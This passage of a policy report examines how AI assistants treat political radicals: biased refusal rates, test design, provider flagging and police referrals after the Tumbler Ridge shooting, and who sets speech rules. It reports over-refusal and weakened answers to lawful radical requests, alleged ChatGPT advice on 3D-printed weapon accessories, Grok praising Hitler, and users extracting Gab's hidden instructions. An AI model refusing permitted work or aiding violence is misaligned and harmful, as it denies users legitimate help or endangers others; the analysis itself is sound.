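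An average refusal rate can hide a lot of unfairness to small groups. Model B in the earlier example wrongly declines 3 per cent of 99,900 lawful requests. Suppose that 1,000 of these requests come from lawful radicals, such as communists, and that the model declines half of them. If it declines about 2.5 per cent of everyone else's requests, its average is still 3 per cent, which the provider would see as a good score.

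A test that could detect this would start with several lawful radical causes, such as common ownership, abolishing the state, secession, a religious state in which unbelievers keep equal rights, and an end to industrial farming. For each cause, the testers would write requests to explain, argue, recruit and organise, along with two variations on each request. One would keep the cause but change the means, so that a leaflet for a general strike became one for burning factories. The other would keep the kind of text but make the cause moderate, so that the leaflet supported a small pay rise.

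If a model treats the strike leaflet like the arson leaflet, it isn't distinguishing radical politics from violence. If it helps more with the pay rise than with the strike, its help depends on how mainstream the request is. If it helps with common ownership but less readily with secession, it favors one radical position over another.

Testers need many requests to detect small differences in refusal rates. They would need about 750 for each cause to reliably distinguish a rate of 3 per cent from one of 6 per cent. Two analysts could not write that many in a reasonable time, but a language model can produce variations on a few dozen good examples, and people can check a sample of the variations.

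The judges should record weaker answers as well as outright refusals. A speech that comes with a warning about Stalin, or is half as long as the moderate version, is a worse answer even though the model technically complied. It would help to hide the cause from some judges and ask them only how well written and persuasive the text is. People tend to find arguments better when they agree with them, so the remaining judges should come from different political backgrounds.

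Requests from nonviolent extremists need to be tested separately, because providers can reasonably choose different rules for them. One company might let its assistant write a campaigner's polite leaflet against equal citizenship, and another might allow only an essay. A tester can't mark either answer wrong without first deciding which rule is right. But the tester can check whether the model follows its provider's published rule, and whether it treats a socialist who wants to take the vote from former factory owners the same way as the campaigner.

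The testers would also have to keep some requests secret. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the next model's training data, and the model can then score well without having improved. FORTRESS includes a private set of prompts for this reason. But a provider that disputes a result, or a secessionist who wants to know how testers treated their cause, needs to see examples. Publishing half the requests for each cause and replacing them regularly would be a fair compromise.

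Finally, they would need to run the test in several languages, because a rule can do most of its harm in one language, as Meta's ban on "shaheed" probably did in Arabic. A model could pass every English comparison and still refuse a request in Kurdish or Tamil for a leaflet about independence, because much of what it learned about Kurdish and Tamil independence movements concerns their armed groups.

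## Flagged conversations, account bans and reports to the police

After an assistant has replied, the provider's staff may still read the chat, close the account or call the police, and the user may not find out until an officer arrives. A provider needs much better evidence for a report than for a refusal, because a radical wrongly reported as a possible attacker may face a search, an interview and a police record, while one who is refused help with a leaflet can still write it alone.

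### From a flag to a phone call

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the company's procedure:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and do for signs of danger. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, the method GIFCT members use to spot copies of known videos.
2. Trained reviewers read what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, find that the user broke the rules or pass it on for closer review.
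3. If the user has earned a ban, OpenAI closes the account, bans the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones.
4. The user can appeal.
5. In a few cases that suggest serious real-world harm, staff investigate in more depth and assess the risk against structured criteria.
6. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI can ban a user just for breaking a rule, and it tells no one but the user about most bans. It reports a user to the police only if there are signs that the user may soon hurt someone.

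Human review matters most to radicals, because OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems can flag a conversation without fully capturing its intent. A reviewer who reads the whole chat can see that the line "How do we take the barracks?" comes from a play about the Easter Rising.

American law largely lets companies decide when to report a user to the police. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider volunteer a user's data in an emergency but sets no standard for when it should, according to APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about a man whom OpenAI reported. Google's general policy allows disclosure if the company reasonably believes it can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Meta promises in its rules on violence to work with the police when there is a genuine risk of physical harm. Both policies cover many products besides chatbots, so they don't show how either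 company would handle a worrying chat with its assistant. Anthropic's usage policy lets the company warn or suspend customers on suspicion, but that provision doesn't cover calling the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including six children, at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

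In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged extensive activity in which she described scenarios involving gun violence (Mother Jones, 2026). About a dozen employees reviewed it, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). Some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) until after the attack.

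OpenAI has given two reasons. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The company also told the *Globe and Mail* that reporting people too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, from a law firm looking into the case. That distress matters, but it is a better reason to handle the visit carefully than to avoid one.

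Much of the trouble came from the word "imminent", because a person can be dangerous long before choosing a date for an attack and may never tell a chatbot the date. OpenAI's leaders were right in the literal sense that no attack was imminent in June, since it was eight months away.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. According to the letter, this work took place "several months ago", so it at least began before the shooting. OpenAI evidently did not apply the looser criteria to cases it had already closed, or did so too late.

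The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar out. She used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. A ban can make matters worse, because the company loses track of what the person writes unless it recognises the new account. O'Leary promised better detection of people who come back after a ban, and a direct line to the Canadian police.

In November, Mother Jones published further allegations about the chats, summarised in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026). ChatGPT allegedly advised Van Rootselaar on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories, explained how to test her gun's magazine and joined in graphic violent fantasies. If the allegations are accurate, the model failed before anyone had to decide whether to call the police.

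British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Perhaps it could have, if officers had talked to the teenager's family or looked for guns. But they might also have left after she told them that what she had written was only fiction.

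### What Canada has required since

Canada's main legislative response, Bill C-34 (the Safe Social Media Act), is not yet law. The government introduced it on 10 June, and a parliamentary committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reported that the new regulator would then take about 18 months to set up. Some of the rules may therefore not work in practice before the second half of 2028.

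The text of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) contains four provisions that bear on violent users of large chatbot services:

- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human being.
- The regulator must publish guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP.
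- Companies must tell the regulator what criteria they use for notifying the police, "if any", and how many notifications they made.
- Nothing in the bill requires a company to search proactively for harmful content.

These provisions do not create a duty to report anyone. But the guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury. That threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, because the harm does not have to be imminent and the company only has to suspect a risk of it.

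The bill is more careful about political content. It counts property damage as terrorism or violent extremism only if the damage could seriously hurt someone, endanger life or seriously threaten public health or safety. This is close to this report's definition of violence. The bill also exempts content with a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, education or art, so a student's essay defending the ANC's sabotage campaign should be safe.

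British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had asked for, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

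The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Until the dispute ends, outsiders will have trouble judging whether the reviewers missed a clear warning or faced a hard case.

### A Florida arrest and 200 referrals

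OpenAI called the authorities about a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. According to APPSO, he described waiting for her with flowers in the car park of her gym, then shooting her and himself if she wouldn't take him back.

OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, and in May 2026 federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. An officer who read them saw repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites USA Today. Investigators also had threatening messages he had sent to the woman. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation.

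The report may well have saved her life. But he had named a victim, a method and a deadline, so the case would probably have met even the old threshold. That case can't show how well OpenAI's reviewers handle someone who names none of these.

Such reports are no longer isolated. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but published no baseline to compare them with (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It also gave no breakdown of the figure (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*). The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The most useful thing it could include is how many of the people OpenAI reported turned out to be dangerous, how many were harmless, and how many had come to its attention through political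 talk.

### Why most flagged users are harmless

Attackers are so rare that even an excellent detector mostly flags other people. Suppose an assistant has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack, and an automated detector flags 90 per cent of the planners and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These assumptions are generous. The detector would flag 900 planners and about a million other people, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 would be planning an attack.

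Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. If they keep 95 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones, 855 planners and about 10,000 other people remain, so planners make up about 8 per cent of those still flagged.

An 8 per cent chance that someone is planning an attack, compared with one in a million for a random user, is far too high to ignore. But twelve out of thirteen such people are harmless, so that chance doesn't justify treating any one of them as an attacker.

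The result depends heavily on how cautious the reviewers are. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two show what might happen if the provider told its reviewers to be stricter or looser about what they pass on:

| Reviewers pass on | Planners | Other people | Share who are planners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only clear cases (70% of true flags, 0.05% of false) | 630 | 500 | 56% |
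| Probable cases (95% and 1%) | 855 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Anything doubtful (99% and 5%) | 891 | 50,000 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from clear cases to probable ones adds about 42 harmless people for each extra planner caught. Lowering it further, to anything doubtful, catches 36 more planners but adds 40,000 harmless people, or about 1,100 for each extra planner. Someone who favours a lower threshold after Tumbler Ridge could reasonably accept the first change and reject the second.

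OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter would come to roughly 800 a year, which is closer to the top row than to the others. This suggests the company still reports only fairly clear cases, although nobody outside it can check how many of the 800 would be real.

Lawful radicals would be overrepresented among the harmless people whom reviewers passed on. Suppose 10 million of the billion users are lawful radicals, hardly any of whom will ever hurt anyone. Because they write about uprisings, occupations and armed struggle, the detector might flag them five times as often as the average user, or 50,000 of them in all. If reviewers also found political talk harder to dismiss, and kept 5 per cent of these flags instead of 1 per cent, they would pass on 2,500 radicals. That would be about a fifth of the harmless people passed on, though radicals are only 1 per cent of users.

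### Where to set the threshold

People who want a lower threshold argue that a missed attack, which can kill a classroom of children, is much worse than an unnecessary police visit, which is unpleasant but usually soon over. The company has also already read the messages, so it can't claim that it respected the user's privacy by keeping quiet. APPSO compares the company's position to the dilemma in *Tarasoff*, where California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists may have to protect people whom their patients threaten.

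Therapists can break confidentiality when someone's life is in danger, which supports letting AI companies report some conversations. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer has only the text and may be unable to tell a confession from a short story. APPSO also warns that people who fear being reported may stop confiding, including those who most need help.

Civil-liberties critics think companies will report too much, whatever the official threshold. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article by Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal group, notes that the bill allows penalties of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. Neilson expects companies to monitor more conversations and pass doubtful ones to the police, which would deter people from discussing politics,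 terrorism or extremist ideologies. The police might then obtain private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's approval to see.

Neilson probably overstates how much monitoring the bill requires. An assistant already reads every message to answer it, so it can direct a user to a crisis line without any employee seeing the chat. His point about incentives is stronger. A provider that doesn't report a user before an attack can expect lawsuits, as OpenAI has found, while a harmless person it reports may never learn who called the police. Fear of liability therefore pushes companies towards reporting, even when the law doesn't require it.

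In *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional implications, the Department of Justice Canada accepts that the measures engage both freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches. The digital rights group OpenMedia has asked MPs to require companies to build rights protections into their safety plans (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). A useful version of this requirement would make companies count the reports they make in error as well as the attackers they miss.

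The danger is greater for dissidents in repressive countries. China's rules on generative AI forbid content that incites people to split the country, even peacefully, and require providers to report anyone who uses their services to break the law. A Tibetan who asks a Chinese assistant for a leaflet on independence could therefore come to the attention of the police without mentioning violence. Foreign companies can also expose dissidents to the police. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for emailing a government directive abroad, after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his account.

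A provider could reduce these risks by no longer strictly requiring that an attack be imminent, while still requiring that the threat be credible. Signs of a credible threat are things a person does or plans, such as choosing a victim, getting a weapon, studying a building or rehearsing the attack in detail. Support for a cause should never count as a sign, and approval of past violence should not be enough by itself. A reviewer can check a doubtful case by asking whether they would make the same decision if the messages supported the opposite cause.

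By this standard, OpenAI should report a communist who asks which entrance a minister uses and says he has bought a rifle. It should not report one who writes that the ruling class will fall only by force, even though he is endorsing violence. It also should not report the user who said the attack on the government office was right, unless he began to talk about carrying out another.

This standard still leaves the hard case of a user in a dictatorship who is preparing to bomb a market. The shoppers' lives matter as much as anyone's, but the police may torture the suspect and arrest his friends. The provider should probably give a warning with only the information needed to prevent the bombing. Handing over two months of chats, as happened in Florida, could expose everyone the suspect had mentioned.

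### Referral to human support

The harm from wrongly suspecting someone depends on what the provider does next. If twelve out of thirteen people in a group are harmless, sending armed officers to all of them is hard to defend, but offering them all somebody to talk to is reasonable. Referral therefore suits the large middle group whose messages are worrying but don't show a credible plan.

ThroughLine, a New Zealand company, already does this for other kinds of crisis. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired it to help users at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. When an assistant detects such a risk, ThroughLine matches the user with one of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026).

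Its founder, Elliot Taylor, told Reuters in April that the company wanted to cover violent extremism too and was in talks with the Christchurch Call about expert guidance. Taylor said the tool would probably pair a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. The technology was being tested but had no release date. Galen Lamphere-Englund, an adviser representing the Christchurch Call, also hoped to offer it to parents and to moderators of gaming forums.

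Taylor mainly argues that cutting people off is dangerous. If an assistant ends the conversation when someone discloses a crisis, "no one knows that happened", and the person may still have no support. The warning is fair, and it applies both to Canada's bill and to OpenAI, which announced in October that ChatGPT may end chats in which a user fixates on violence. An interruption that connects a furious user to a counsellor could help, but one that shows a phone number and closes the chat may just send the user to a less careful chatbot. New York University research cited by Reuters found that heavier moderation had driven sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram.

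Nobody has yet shown that such referrals prevent violence. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, called the tool "a good and necessary idea" but told Reuters that its success may depend on follow-up and on the services people are referred to. The closest evidence, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's trial of unsolicited messages, is discouraging, though people who come to an assistant themselves may be more willing to accept help. A provider could test this by recording, without names, how many people it referred, how many reached a human and how many were still talking to one a month later.

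The tool could also do harm if it referred nonviolent extremists to a mental health service because of their politics. Offering a referral makes sense for someone who talks of joining an armed group or can't stop imagining an attack.

ThroughLine had not decided by April whether its tool might alert the authorities about dangerous users. Taylor said the company would consider the risk of making someone's behaviour worse. The company should tell users what it decides before they start talking. A counsellor who secretly passed names to the police might stop one attacker, but other potential attackers would be unlikely to call once people found out.

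## Who should set the boundary

About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, and the company's leaders decided not to call the police. Nobody outside OpenAI could have overruled them. Most decisions about political speech in AI systems are made the same way. A company decides which leaflets its assistant will write, and neither the user nor the people attacked in the leaflets have a say. Governments, the public, independent experts and users all have some claim to share that power.

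### Providers and their owners

The case for letting providers set the boundary is mostly practical. They know what their models can do, can correct a bad rule within days, and take the blame when something goes wrong. If providers didn't set the boundary, a government might.

OpenAI has described its process in the most detail. It explained in March 2026 that anyone at the company may comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and that dozens of people have written parts of it. A broad group from different departments approves each update. Many employees can therefore object, but none of them is accountable to the public.

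Publishing a specification mainly helps outsiders notice when the rules change. It doesn't stop the company that wrote the rules from changing them. Mowshowitz noticed that under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's specification, whoever held the highest level of authority could change the other rules. OpenAI has since put its fixed rules at a higher "root" level, but it writes those too.

Elon Musk's control of Grok is the clearest example of what an owner can do. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this objectively false and said he was working on it. On 6 July his company, xAI, instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted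 the posts, removed the instruction and apologised. It blamed a separate code change, live for 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

Musk surely didn't want Grok to praise Hitler, so the changes he did want are better evidence of an owner's power. The New York Times later reported that when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk apologised for the "idiotic" answer and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates. Neither answer is extremist, but one man had replaced a debatable political opinion with another for everyone who used Grok.

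An owner can also make a model safer. Grok 4 later had the second-lowest average risk score of the ten chatbots Dukić and colleagues tested.

Gab's Arya is a different case because Gab wanted a chatbot with far-right opinions. In 2024 users got Arya to reveal its hidden instructions, in which Gab told it to believe that the Holocaust was exaggerated and that the 2020 US election was rigged. American law lets Gab do this, and some people choose Arya for its politics. But when the instructions are hidden, even those people can't tell whether an answer is based on evidence or on Gab's instructions.

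### Britain's definition of extremism

Governments have a stronger claim than companies to make rules for everyone, at least where voters can remove them and courts can overrule them. However, radicals often want to change or replace the government, so a government that defines extremism is judging its own opponents.

Britain used to define extremism as "vocal or active opposition to our fundamental values", including democracy and individual liberty, as the law firm Withers' *Protecting charities from abuse for extremist purposes* (2024) recounts. A preacher who merely argued against democracy would have met that definition. The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* (2024) is narrower in most respects. It requires someone to promote an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance, with one of three aims:

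1. to destroy other people's fundamental rights and freedoms
2. to undermine or replace liberal parliamentary democracy and democratic rights
3. to intentionally create "a permissive environment" for either of these

Officials normally look for at least three instances of such behaviour within six months. The definition does not create a criminal offence. Ministers introduced it to stop departments from accidentally giving extremists money, a platform or legitimacy. It exempts lawful protest and parties that seek constitutional change, such as Scottish independence, by democratic means.

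The referendum campaigner is harder to classify. Ending a minority's equal citizenship would destroy a fundamental right, which fits the first aim in the definition. But the government also says that lawfully campaigning to change the law is not extremism, and the campaigner is doing that. A provider that adopted this definition would still have to decide the hardest case for itself.

Humanists UK's *Extremists ‘negate the fundamental rights and freedoms of others’* (2024) welcomes parts of the definition but calls others vague and potentially arbitrary. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) approved of the attention to behaviour but warned that a narrow focus on ideology would work badly now that people are increasingly drawn into violent online communities rather than specific groups.

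The definition has not changed since 2024, but the government is using it more widely. A Conservative government wrote it, and in March 2026 the Labour minister Steve Reed promised to embed it across government, working closely with the police. In the same statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), he promised an annual "State of Extremism" report and new powers for the Charity Commission to shut down charities. The first report is due by the end of 2026, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary business. The Charity Commission's guidance already uses the definition, which was written to decide whom ministers should meet, so it could soon influence which charities are shut down.

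Officials can also widen a definition through the signs they look for. In November 2026 Christian Today's *Leaked Home Office report links 'Christian extremism' to traditionalist beliefs* reported that an internal document listed concerns about immigration, multiculturalism and changing social values among the characteristics of "Christian extremism". In 2024 the government had denied that people with conservative views would count as extremists. The leaked document does not set policy or define extremism, but officials who learn to associate a lawful opinion with extremism will probably look harder at people who hold it.

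### The American memorandum

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on 25 September 2025, two weeks after the assassination of Charlie Kirk. The best argument for it is that the attacks it cites were real, including two attempts on Trump's life, the killing of a healthcare executive and a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas the day before the signing. The memorandum directs investigators to focus on crimes, including the funding of violence, and to stay within the law.

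But the full text of the White House memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), also lists "common threads" behind the violence, including anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity, "extremism on migration, race, and gender" and hostility towards people with traditional views on family, religion and morality. It orders the attorney general to identify "recurrent motivations" and other indicators to help investigators prevent attacks. A communist who wants to abolish private property therefore holds one of the listed opinions without having done anything. Hardly any opponents of capitalism would be attackers, even if every attacker shared that view.

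The political scientist Melinda Haas explains in Katie Couric Media's *Inside the Little-Known Tool the Trump Administration Is Using* (2026) that NSPM-7 creates no new crimes. Prosecutors rely on older laws, such as those on conspiracy and material support. In June 2026 a court in Texas sentenced eight people over an armed confrontation at the Prairieland immigration detention centre. One man received 100 years, and others who never fired a weapon received decades. In Minnesota, prosecutors charged 15 activists with conspiracy and assault. The indictment mentions a bullhorn, a devil emoji and a sweatshirt with the words "I'm Antifa!".

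Shooting at a detention centre is violent extremism by any definition, and prosecutors have a duty to pursue it, but a sweatshirt is only evidence of an opinion. Haas reports that judges in Minnesota have dismissed roughly half of similar federal cases for lack of evidence. Courts can therefore correct some of the mistakes, but only after the defendants have been arrested and prosecuted.

The policy has also spread. In a December 2025 memo, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, asked the FBI to list groups that might be involved in domestic terrorism. Lawfare, an American law and security site, noted that the memo contained the usual assurances about free speech but argued that it turned terrorism powers into a standing programme. FIRE pointed out that some of its limits depend on official discretion, so this president or a successor could change them. *Enemies of the State* (Jindia and Benavidez,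 2026), a critical report for the advocacy group Free Press, says the government has since labelled opponents of data centres "anti-technology extremists".

Other critics object to what the policy leaves out. The Democratic senator Chuck Schumer complained in a letter to the Justice Department that it ignored a white supremacist training camp in Tennessee (Schumer, 2026). Civil liberties groups from across the political spectrum denounced NSPM-7 in August (Talking Points Memo, *Civil Liberties Groups From Across Political Spectrum Denounce Trump’s NSPM-7*, 2026), but it remains in force.

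The leaked British report reportedly associates extremism with worries about changing social values, and the American memorandum with hostility towards people who hold traditional ones. Both make the same mistake, though about opposite opinions. A provider that trained its detectors on both lists would treat a large share of each country's people as suspected extremists.

### Russia and China

Russia passed its law on extremist activity in 2002, when Chechen separatists and neo-Nazi gangs were killing people. At first, stirring up hostility between social groups counted as extremism only if it involved violence or calls for violence, but parliament removed that condition in 2007.

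Russian courts have since applied the law to people who plainly threaten nobody. In 2017 the Supreme Court banned the organisation of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse to fight in wars. A Moscow court banned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption foundation in 2021, and another court declared Meta extremist in 2022. In 2023 the Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement", which has no offices and, like antifa, no formal membership, so anyone might be accused of belonging to it. Since September 2025 Russia has also fined people for deliberately searching online for material on its extremist list.

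An assistant that followed Russian court rulings on extremism would have to treat Navalny's reports on stolen public money as extremist. Most of the people these rulings affect are no more than radicals, and many only want officials to obey the existing constitution.

China's interim rules for generative AI also remain in force. They ban even peaceful calls for secession and require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. A technical standard sets out how companies should test their models. Under it, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions the authorities want refused, but no more than 5 per cent of a second set, which covers subjects such as Chinese culture and history.

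This tests for both harmful compliance and over-refusal, which many Western benchmarks don't do. But its fairness depends on who decides which questions a model should answer and which it should refuse. Here the state decides, so a model can get a perfect score and still refuse to help a Tibetan secessionist.

### The order against "woke" AI

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

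There is a decent case for this, since a government office that serves everyone shouldn't use a chatbot that campaigns for one party. OpenAI already asks its models to be objective by default. The order also lets companies comply partly by disclosing their instructions and test results, which would have exposed Arya's instructions.

But the order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology and names no idea from the right. It covers only what the government buys, but a company may not want to train a separate model for everyone else. To keep federal contracts, it might change its model's answers on race and sex for users around the world. A later president could use the same power against nationalism or religion.

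These five measures, which are all in force, compare as follows:

| Measure | Does it cover peaceful politics? | What it leads to | Recent change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK definition (2024) | Yes, if the ideology is hateful or intolerant, but with exemptions for lawful campaigns | Loss of official contact and funding | Labour is extending its use |
| NSPM-7 (2025) | It directs investigators to crimes but treats some opinions as common threads | Investigation and prosecution under older laws | Long sentences in June 2026 |
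| Russia's extremism law (2002) | Yes | Bans, fines and prison | Fines for searching, since 2025 |
| China's AI rules (2023) | Yes, including peaceful secession | Penalties for providers, who must also report lawbreakers | National testing standard in 2025 |
| US order on "woke" AI (2025) | Yes, by setting political standards for AI systems | Loss of federal contracts | Agencies had to change their purchasing by March 2026 |

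### Asking the public

If neither companies nor governments can be trusted to judge their critics, the public could set the boundary. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a chatbot. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers kept statements that had support in both main opinion groups and turned them into a constitution for training a model.

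About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes the experiment, reports that the model trained on the public's ideas was as capable as one trained on Anthropic's rules and less biased. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively where the other model refused.

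The direct effect on Anthropic's products was small. The company added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024, but kept control of the rest.

The method was also badly suited to setting this boundary. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put individual liberty or the common good first, so the researchers left that question out. Keeping only what both groups liked made the model fairer, but it avoided the disputes that a rule on extremism has to settle.

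OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people to judge answers rather than propose principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around sexual or graphic content, criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and political content, which is the kind of speech this report covers.

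After the survey, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content on any subject for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The refusal was probably right, because people who judge one answer at a time can't see the effects of an assistant writing a million of them. OpenAI admitted that the survey did not ask participants to consider those effects.

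OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. The rule on extremist agendas is at the top, so the public had the least influence over it. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI never asked them whether its final wording matched what they had meant.

The more basic objection is that a majority may want to silence a minority. McClosky's survey showed that people can support free speech in principle and still want to suppress particular opinions.

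A better experiment would have a smaller group spend several weekends on a few hard cases, such as the courteous leaflet against equal citizenship. The group should include some lawful radicals, and it would hear from the campaigner, the minority and people who know how models fail. The company would then have to adopt the group's answer or publish its reasons for refusing. The group should have no power to remove an unpopular minority's basic protections.

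### Boards, experts and human rights

An independent body could protect unpopular users better than a vote, because its members don't need to please a majority. The obvious model is Meta's Oversight Board, which persuaded the company to abandon its blanket rule on "shaheed". But Meta funds the Board, and must follow its decisions on individual posts but not its advice on policy. When Meta rewrote its hate speech rules in January 2025, the Board complained that the company had acted hastily and had not said whether it had studied the effects on human rights.

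A board for AI would also be unable to see most of the evidence. Anyone can report a public post, but a minority doesn't learn that an assistant wrote a leaflet against it until the leaflet arrives. A user who gets a weak speech may not know that an opponent got a better one. Besides hearing appeals, the board would therefore need the power to test models itself, with matched requests on behalf of different causes, and to examine a random sample of refusals and bans with the users' names removed.

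Expert panels are more useful for recognising dangerous material than for deciding which political causes an assistant should help with. A chemist can tell whether instructions for a bomb would work, and a former militant may recognise a recruitment message that a reviewer would miss. But neither has special authority on whether an assistant should help people campaign for a theocracy. The experts who scored the Elevate benchmark disagreed about where harm begins, and more experts might not have settled the disagreement.

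International human rights law offers a standard that no single company or government wrote. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, say companies should respect those rights wherever they operate. A provider that followed this standard would have to justify restrictions on political speech much as governments must, and a ban on anti-capitalist opinions would easily fail that test. It would also give the provider a principled reason to refuse Russia's demands.

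Human rights law is less helpful with close cases. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has argued that it is too open to interpretation to settle most moderation disputes, and that companies can use it to make their own preferences look legitimate. A provider could justify writing the referendum campaigner's leaflet by citing free expression, or justify refusing by citing Article 5 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which nobody has a right to destroy the rights of others. Human rights law therefore works best as a limit on what companies and governments may forbid, with somebody else deciding the cases within that limit.

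### Letting users choose

People could also set the politics of their own assistants. A communist might want a Marxist explanation of economic news, and a conservative Catholic might want advice on schools that starts from church teaching. Newspaper readers already make such choices. OpenAI has said that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, and that future work could define several defaults for different value systems.

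People may choose assistants that agree with them. Users already trust a chatbot more when it supports their conspiracy theory, and an assistant that always shared their politics might never give them a reason to reconsider. Adults take the same risk with friends and churches. The risk justifies making assistants objective by default, but it does not justify denying a partisan one to people who ask for it.

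OpenAI already partly achieves this by requiring an explicit request, because someone who has asked for partisan answers knows that they will be partisan. Users of Arya don't get the same protection if Gab decides the slant in secret. The same is true of staff whose employer makes their chatbot favour one party, and of pupils whose school does so.

Some rules should hold whatever political setting the user chooses. A Marxist assistant can argue that strikes work, but it shouldn't invent wage figures or deny Stalin's crimes, because choosing a viewpoint doesn't mean asking for false facts. It should say that it is partisan if anyone asks. Like a conservative assistant, it should refuse to help with violence or threats, and it should also refuse to write campaign material against other people's citizenship, because these harm people who didn't choose the setting.

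### Does competition solve the problem?

If several companies offer assistants with different politics, each has less power over what people can say. A secessionist whom one assistant refuses can try another, or download a model and run it at home. This choice protects users, and it's a good reason for governments not to impose a single political standard on the industry.

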